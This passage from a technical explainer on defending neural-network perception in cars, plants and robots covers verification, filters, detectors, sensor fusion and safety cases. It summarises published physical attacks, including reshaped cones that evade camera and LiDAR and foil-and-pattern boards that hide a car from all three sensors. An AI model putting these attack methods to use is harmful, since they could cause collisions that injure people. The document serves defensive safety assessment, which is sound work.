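They then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the range of possible steering commands, and they used the equations of motion to work out which cells the aircraft could reach next. A cell was safe if no chain of steps from it led off the runway. This proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway from nearly every starting position there with a small heading error. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, it would be near the centre within 16 seconds.

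The guarantee holds only for images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained it on 8-by-16-pixel flight simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of one runway. They also restricted the two extra numbers because extreme values produced flawed images. An attacker who painted a false line on the runway would create an image outside that set, so the proof offers no protection against adversarial attacks. *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), a study of aircraft landing, calculates the view from the camera's geometry instead of using a learned generator. This method is easier to trust, but it too covers only the scene described by its equations.

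In the most recent work, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied emergency braking by a car up to 60 metres from an obstacle and travelling at up to 30 metres a second (67 mph), with a camera image 32 pixels square. They divided these distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using a greyscale image generator from earlier research, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision from each of the other 3,464. The best earlier method had left 38% undecided. Most of the collisions were unavoidable, because from about 32% of the distances and speeds even full braking could not stop the car in time.

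For colour images, the existing generator made the problem too big for the memory of a leading AI chip. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a 29,000-parameter generator that has extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. The new generator reproduced simulated camera images more faithfully than the old one, which had 130 times as many parameters. With it, they settled over 80% of the cells. They tested its accuracy only on simulated images, and there is no proof that the generator's images match a real camera's.

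### Is the obstacle scale or specification?

Akinwande and colleagues' results give some support to the view that verification mainly needs faster programs. The grey-image problem took 1,043 hours on one chip, and they expect the colour version to take about 3,600 hours. With a larger network for reading distances, they could prove only 10 cells safe in about 10 hours, compared with 120 for a simpler network, although the larger network's distance errors were less than half as big. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify. Time limits also matter for single images. In tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN spent up to 1,000 seconds on each image and still left 14.33% undecided for one network.

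Network size has become less of an obstacle, however. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues knew of no complete method that worked beyond about 100,000 units, and the 2026 competition included proofs about a network with 138 million parameters. More computing will not define everything a camera might see. For attacks, that definition would have to include stickers, projected light and painted lines, in every position and in any weather. A better specification can also reduce the computing needed, as the small colour generator did. The specification therefore looks like the harder problem for cameras. PatchCleanser avoids part of that problem by using a *D* that is simple to state and close to what an attacker with a printer can do.

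The balance is different in a plant, where a network may read a few dozen sensors and each reading has a physical range. The remaining-life networks in the competition are of this kind, and seven programs answered every question about them, including questions about changes of 5% to 40% to between 2 and 16 inputs. An assessor could pose a similar question about the anomaly detector that Erba and colleagues deceived by altering four of 82 readings. *D* would contain every possible value of those four readings, with the other 78 unchanged. For a given disturbance, a verifier would try to prove that the alarm sounds whatever the four values are, or find values that silence it. Current programs can probably handle a detector of that size. Engineers would still have to supply the true readings for each disturbance, including disturbances the plant has never had.

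## Limiting the harm and making the safety case

Neither tests nor proofs can yet rule out every input that would fool the network in a car, plant or robot, so engineers also have to limit the harm a fooled network can do. They can clean the sensor data, strengthen the network, or add parts that keep the machine safe whatever the network outputs.

### Filters and retraining

A filter alters the sensor data to try to remove the attack. Median smoothing, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, which removes fine patterns. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tried it against a traffic cone whose shape they had altered to escape detection. The smoothing lowered the attack's success rate from over 90% to 66%, and the networks still detected an ordinary cone. With heavier smoothing, they missed ordinary cones too. The altered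 cone had not been designed to beat the filter, and adaptive attacks have beaten filters of this type before.

Other filters look for a patch and cover it. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared these defences against patches that hide people. They used average precision, which rewards finding people without false detections. The average score was 30.7 out of 100 with no defence and 76.5 with the best, NutNet. NutNet took 71 milliseconds per image, about twice the gap between frames at 30 images a second. Another defence, PAD, did almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time a car at 30 mph travels 400 metres. With printed patches, the defences did worst when the patch roughly faced the camera, as a patch on the road ahead would. Adaptive attacks could get past many of the defences.

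Filters inside the sensor guard against a narrower range of attacks. According to a 2025 review of sensor attacks, also titled *SoK*, newer LiDARs check the timing of returning pulses or encode the pulses they send, which helps them reject an attacker's laser. These checks cannot reject a misleading solid object, because it reflects the LiDAR's own pulses.

Adversarial training changes the network instead. Cao and colleagues found the full method too slow because each step requires calculating how the object would look to both sensors. With a faster version, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. Adding adversarial objects to one camera network's training data worked better, lowering the attack's success rate to 69% without reducing performance on ordinary objects. In image classifiers, greater robustness has usually meant somewhat lower accuracy on ordinary images, and training against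 one kind of change often leaves a network vulnerable to another.

### Raising an alarm

An attack detector checks the driving network's input without changing the network. The detector in *AD²* compares the overlapping views of three cameras, and each view with the previous one from the same camera, because an attack tends to make them inconsistent. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each. But the test used the same three attacks as the detector's training, and nobody tried to evade the detector.

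The test also included too few normal images to establish a low false-alarm rate. None of the 1,780 normal images caused a false alarm, but by the formula for clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.17%. At 20 samples a second, that would be one false alarm every 30 seconds.

An alarm is useful only if the machine has a safe response to it. If a car stops in its lane at every alarm, an attacker can stop it by setting off the detector, without fooling the driving network. Slowing down is usually a better first response, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives other sensors more time.

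### Comparing several sensors

Manufacturers often present fusion, which combines data from several sensors, as a defence. How much it protects depends on the stage at which the data are combined. In late fusion, each sensor has its own network, and rules or another network combine the results. In feature-level fusion, a single network combines partly processed data from all the sensors, and one corrupted sensor can spoil the whole result.

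In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) blurred recorded camera images and left the radar data untouched. Strong blur cut the average precision of two object detectors by about a quarter, whereas removing 70% of the radar points cut it by less than 3%. These detectors generally look for objects in the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian's radar reflection may therefore never reach the planner, so an assessor should not count the radar as a second barrier.

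Camera-LiDAR fusion has a similar weakness. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six fusion models with patches that only the camera could detect. A patch on an object lowered the average confidence that the object was present from 0.728 to 0.156. A patch on the road also hid nearby objects, but only from two of the models.

With late fusion, an attacker has to fool every sensor. Cao and colleagues did this with a single object. Changing an object's shape changes both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects LiDAR, so they searched for shapes that both the camera and LiDAR networks would miss. They had white-box access to the networks in Baidu Apollo and Autoware. In simulation, an Apollo car at 30 km/h hit a cone altered this way in all 100 runs and an ordinary cone in none. Hitting a plastic cone might not hurt anyone, but an attacker could make the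 collision more dangerous by filling the cone with granite.

The physical evidence is less complete because the researchers never ran the whole attack on a full-size self-driving car. Using data from a LiDAR on a real car, the detection network missed a printed block in 107 of 108 frames but found an ordinary box in 84 of 99. In a separate test at about one-seventh scale, detection from both the camera and the LiDAR missed the cone at 18 of 20 positions.

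Radar can detect a car that an attack hides from cameras and LiDAR, but it can be fooled too. In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier roof-mounted object on recorded scenes with simulated radar. The object hid a car from the camera in 99% of frames and from the LiDAR in 49%, but the radar found the car every time. The researchers then defeated all three sensors with two small boards covered with metal foil and a coloured pattern. The foil deflects radar waves, the pattern misleads the camera network, and the boards' positions disturb the LiDAR data.

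Drones held the boards near a parked car while a real test vehicle drove towards it. All three sensors missed the car in 90% of frames, and none detected it from more than 15 metres away. A vehicle needs roughly that distance to stop from 30 mph, though the fastest test was at 20 mph. The attack also worked when the boards were placed on the parked car and disguised as advertisements. It required white-box access and a road chosen in advance, so a capable attacker is more likely to use it than a vandal.

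False objects can also appear in two sensors at once. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 laser attack that deceived all eight perception programs tested, including some that combine camera and LiDAR. The attack places false points along the camera's line of sight to a real object, so the camera and LiDAR seem to agree. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) inserted matching camera and LiDAR data into 400 recorded scenes, and the detector accepted the false car or pedestrian in 85.5% of them. The inserted objects came from real scenes, so a good detector should accept them. The result shows that both sensors can agree on an object that isn't there, but it doesn't show that anyone could aim both signals accurately at a moving car.

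Another review, *SoK* (2026), found that only a few of 48 studies of perception attacks examined fusion, and that few tested their attacks in the real world.

The rule for combining sensors also determines which attack is easier. Suppose each of three sensors has its own network, and an attacker has an independent 20% chance of fooling each one.

| The car reacts to an object if | Hiding attack succeeds | Appearing attack succeeds |
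|---|---|---|
| any one sensor detects it | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| at least two detect it | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| all three detect it | 48.8% | 0.8% |

A slow shuttle can use the first rule, because needless braking rarely hurts anyone at 10 mph. The choice is harder on a motorway. Sensors also disagree in normal operation. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) points out that a camera in the dark will miss a real obstacle that LiDAR detects, so a crude consistency check would discard the obstacle.

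### When one in a million is really one in a thousand

Suppose an emergency brake and a main driving program each fail once in 1,000 demands, a demand being an occasion when they have to work. Multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. The general rule, however, is

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

The second factor, the chance that the brake fails when the main program has failed, is one in 1,000 only if the main program's failure doesn't make the brake's failure more likely. If every input that defeats the main program also defeats the brake, the second factor is 1, and the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as either would alone.

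| What the two barriers share | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A common cause behind 1% of each barrier's failures | 1 in 91,000 |
| An attack that defeats both, present on 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| The same attack, at the spot where the attacker has placed it | Certain |

Zhu and colleagues measured the same collapse on real sensors. Without the attack, the LiDAR missed the parked car in 3% of frames and the camera missed it in 1%. If those misses were independent, both would miss it in 0.03% of frames. With the boards in place, the LiDAR missed it in 96% of frames, the camera in 93% and the radar in 100%.

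To justify multiplying the failure probabilities of two barriers, an assessor has to trace what the barriers share, such as a sensor, training data, a power supply or a data link. The assessor should also look for any single object or signal that could affect both. For example, a camera and a radar share no electronics, but one foil-covered board in front of them can affect both.

### A simple controller that can take over

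A trusted controller is a short program, with its own sensor, that overrides the network when the machine nears a dangerous state. Its rule has to be simple enough for engineers to check completely. For braking, it can be to stop whenever the distance to an obstacle falls to

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *t* the controller's delay and *a* the braking rate. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car at 30 mph has to start braking 17.7 metres away. The formula also limits the car's speed. If the sensor is reliable only up to 40 metres, the car should not exceed 46 mph, since above that speed it could not stop within the distance its sensor covers.

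Rules based on a GPS route have blocked steering attacks in simulation. The evidence on a fuller safety controller is mixed. *AD²* compared two driving programs on one simulated route, scoring each out of 100. When an attack added false objects to every image, Transfuser scored 5 and Interfuser, which has a safety controller, scored 50. Under continuous blur, both scored below 2. Interfuser's controller depends on what its network detects, so it cannot help much when those detections are badly wrong. Even without an attack, Interfuser drove so cautiously that it ran out of time after completing 74% of the route.

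An independent brake does not always prevent a crash. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which emergency brakes in popular cars failed to do so 60% of the time. An assessor who assigns such a brake a one in 1,000 chance of failure needs evidence for that particular brake.

### Speed and distance around robots

A robot arm can have a similar override. A safety-rated laser scanner measures how close people are, and a separate circuit slows or stops the arm before they can reach it. The method in ISO/TS 15066, simplified here, sets the minimum distance at

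*S* = *v*<sub>person</sub> × (*t*<sub>react</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>) + *v*<sub>robot</sub> × *t*<sub>react</sub> + *d*<sub>stop</sub> + *C*,

where *d*<sub>stop</sub> is how far the arm moves while stopping, and *C* allows for reach and measurement error.

For a person walking at 1.6 metres a second and an arm moving at 1 metre a second, *S* is about 1.1 metres if the circuit reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm stops in another 0.3 seconds and *C* is 0.2 metres. If the arm moves at a quarter of that speed with the same braking, *S* is about half a metre. The protection takes up floor space and slows the work.

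The calculation does not involve the network that moves the arm, so no patch shown to that network can change it. The calculation loses that independence if the person detector is itself a neural network that processes camera images. Stopping the arm can also be dangerous, for example if the gripper then drops a heavy part.

Relying on the robot's own model instead would be premature. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 industrial criteria, and even the highest-rated model met only a fraction of them.

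### Hard-wired shutdown in a plant

A hard-wired shutdown consists of a separate sensor, a relay and a valve or switch, with no connection to the plant's data network. False readings sent to the anomaly detector cannot reach it. If such a device develops a hidden fault at a rate λ per year and engineers test it every *T* years, it will fail on a fraction of demands of about

λ × *T* / 2.

If a safety device develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average and is tested yearly, the chance that it won't work when needed is 1%. Testing it every three months lowers that chance to 0.25%, but requires more maintenance and may cause more interruptions.

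The shutdown must also act early enough. If a reactor warms by 2 °C a minute and keeps warming for three minutes after the heating is off, the switch has to trip at least 6 °C below the limit. The shutdown responds only to the quantities it measures.

Many plants use programmable safety controllers instead of plain relays, and these controllers can be attacked. In 2017, malware known as Triton got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down safely, apparently because the attackers had made a mistake. An assessor should therefore ask whether anyone can reprogram the shutdown system over a network.

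### Why standards for random faults fit an attacker poorly

Traditional safety standards treat hardware failures as random. At its highest safety level, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours of operation. For 100,000 cars that each drive 400 hours a year, that allows 0.4 failures a year. Engineers can support such a figure because components wear out at measurable rates and a worn chip in one car has no effect on other cars.

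An attack has no such rate. It may never happen, or it may affect every car that passes a junction on a given day. Unlike a worn chip, an attacker can choose the time and place and try again after a failure. Fault rates also exclude errors caused by adversarial examples, because no component has broken.

It is more useful to assess separately how hard the attack would be and how likely it is to injure someone if it happens. Tests can measure the likelihood of injury, but the difficulty of the attack is a judgement about people, and an assessor should not present it as a failure rate.

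### What the standards and laws require

The table gives the position in December 2026 for the rules that matter most here.

| Document | What it covers | What it requires or advises | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault | Search for known and unknown situations that the vehicle handles dangerously, and reduce the risk | Voluntary; published 2022 |
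| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Safety requirements for the AI and its data, a reasoned argument that it meets them, and monitoring in use | Voluntary; published 2024 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Cybersecurity of road vehicles | Threat analysis and risk treatment from design to disposal | Voluntary; published 2021 |
| UN Regulation 155 | Type approval of vehicles in countries that apply it | A certified security management system, a risk assessment for each vehicle type, and monitoring of attacks | In the EU, binding for new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
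| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Accuracy, robustness and resistance to attack, including adversarial examples | Binding once it applies; dates below |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines, including industrial robots | Control systems that withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Guidance from CISA and partner agencies | AI in industrial plants | A reason for using AI at all, testing, human oversight and a way to fail safely | Advice; published December 2025 |

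An adversarial sticker can fall between two standards, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 deals with a sign that dirt or sunlight makes hard to read, but it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/SAE 21434 deals with attackers, but its users usually think of software break-ins, and putting a sticker on a sign doesn't involve one. A company's safety and security teams may each assume that the other has covered the sticker. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that ISO/SAE 21434 includes sensor integrity but does not specify technical countermeasures for detecting false data.

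ISO/SAE 21434 lets engineers rate an attack by the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment it requires. This rating suits adversarial examples better than a failure rate does, but the effort required can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a pattern that others can print.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples and requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate". It sets no limit on how often attacks may succeed. It does not apply directly to type-approved cars, but the Act requires the European Commission to take the article's requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. It does apply to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas or electricity, so a traffic signal controlled by a learned model may fall under it sooner than a self-driving car.

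As passed in 2024, the Act set starting dates of 2 August 2026 for those uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. An assessor should take the date and the list of covered products from the current consolidated text.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires an outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A robot maker that relies on such a component to detect people will therefore need this assessment as well as its own declaration.

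### Assembling the safety case

A safety case starts with a claim specific enough for a test to disprove. For a hypothetical driverless shuttle on a fixed route, the claim could be that, at up to 20 mph, no pattern shown to its camera will make it hit a pedestrian who is already in its path. "The shuttle is secure against adversarial attacks" would be too vague to test. At 20 mph, with a delay of 0.3 seconds before braking at 6 m/s², the shuttle needs 9.3 metres to stop.

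Searching for patterns can never establish this, so the testers assume the attack has succeeded. They replace the camera network's output with "nothing ahead" and drive the shuttle at a soft dummy, leaving the separate radar brake to stop it. If it stops in all 300 independent runs, in varied weather and with varied dummies, the brake's failure rate in those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence. That result covers every attack on the camera alone, including ones not yet invented. The testers also feed in a false pedestrian at the worst moment to measure how hard the shuttle brakes and whether a following car could stop.

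A plant engineer can run the same kind of test by forcing the network's output to its most dangerous value and checking that the shutdown acts in time. Certificates and attack trials still provide useful evidence of how often the barrier will be needed.

The safety case must then list its assumptions. The main one here is that the attacker cannot also deceive the radar. Zhu and colleagues' boards show that this is possible, so the assessor must either test the brake against such boards or state that the claim does not cover them. Other assumptions are that the speed limiter works, that the radar brake takes no data from the camera, and that staff find and remove a hostile pattern within a day.

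To estimate the residual risk, suppose shuttles pass the attacked spot 200 times before staff remove the pattern, and a pedestrian is in the way on one pass in 50. The brake then has to work four times, and at a failure rate of up to 1%, the attack would cause at most about 0.04 collisions on average. If such an attack happened once in ten years, that would be 0.004 collisions a year. The 0.04 is based on tests and traffic counts, but the 0.004 also depends on a guess about how often attacks happen, so the safety case should give both figures and say which one depends on the guess. Whoever accepts the risk, such as the operator or a regulator, should sign for the 0.04 collisions per attack in case the guess is wrong.

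Finally, the case lists the events that reopen it. A change to the radar, the brakes or the top speed would invalidate the 300 runs, as would a published attack that fools radar from the roadside or a hostile pattern that stayed up for a week. A new version of the camera network need not invalidate them, since they assumed the network had failed completely. The operator should also log every occasion when the camera and radar disagree without an obvious reason, because a cluster at one junction may be the first sign of an attack. Until the assessor has reviewed the case, the shuttle can run at 10 mph, where it needs only three metres to stop.
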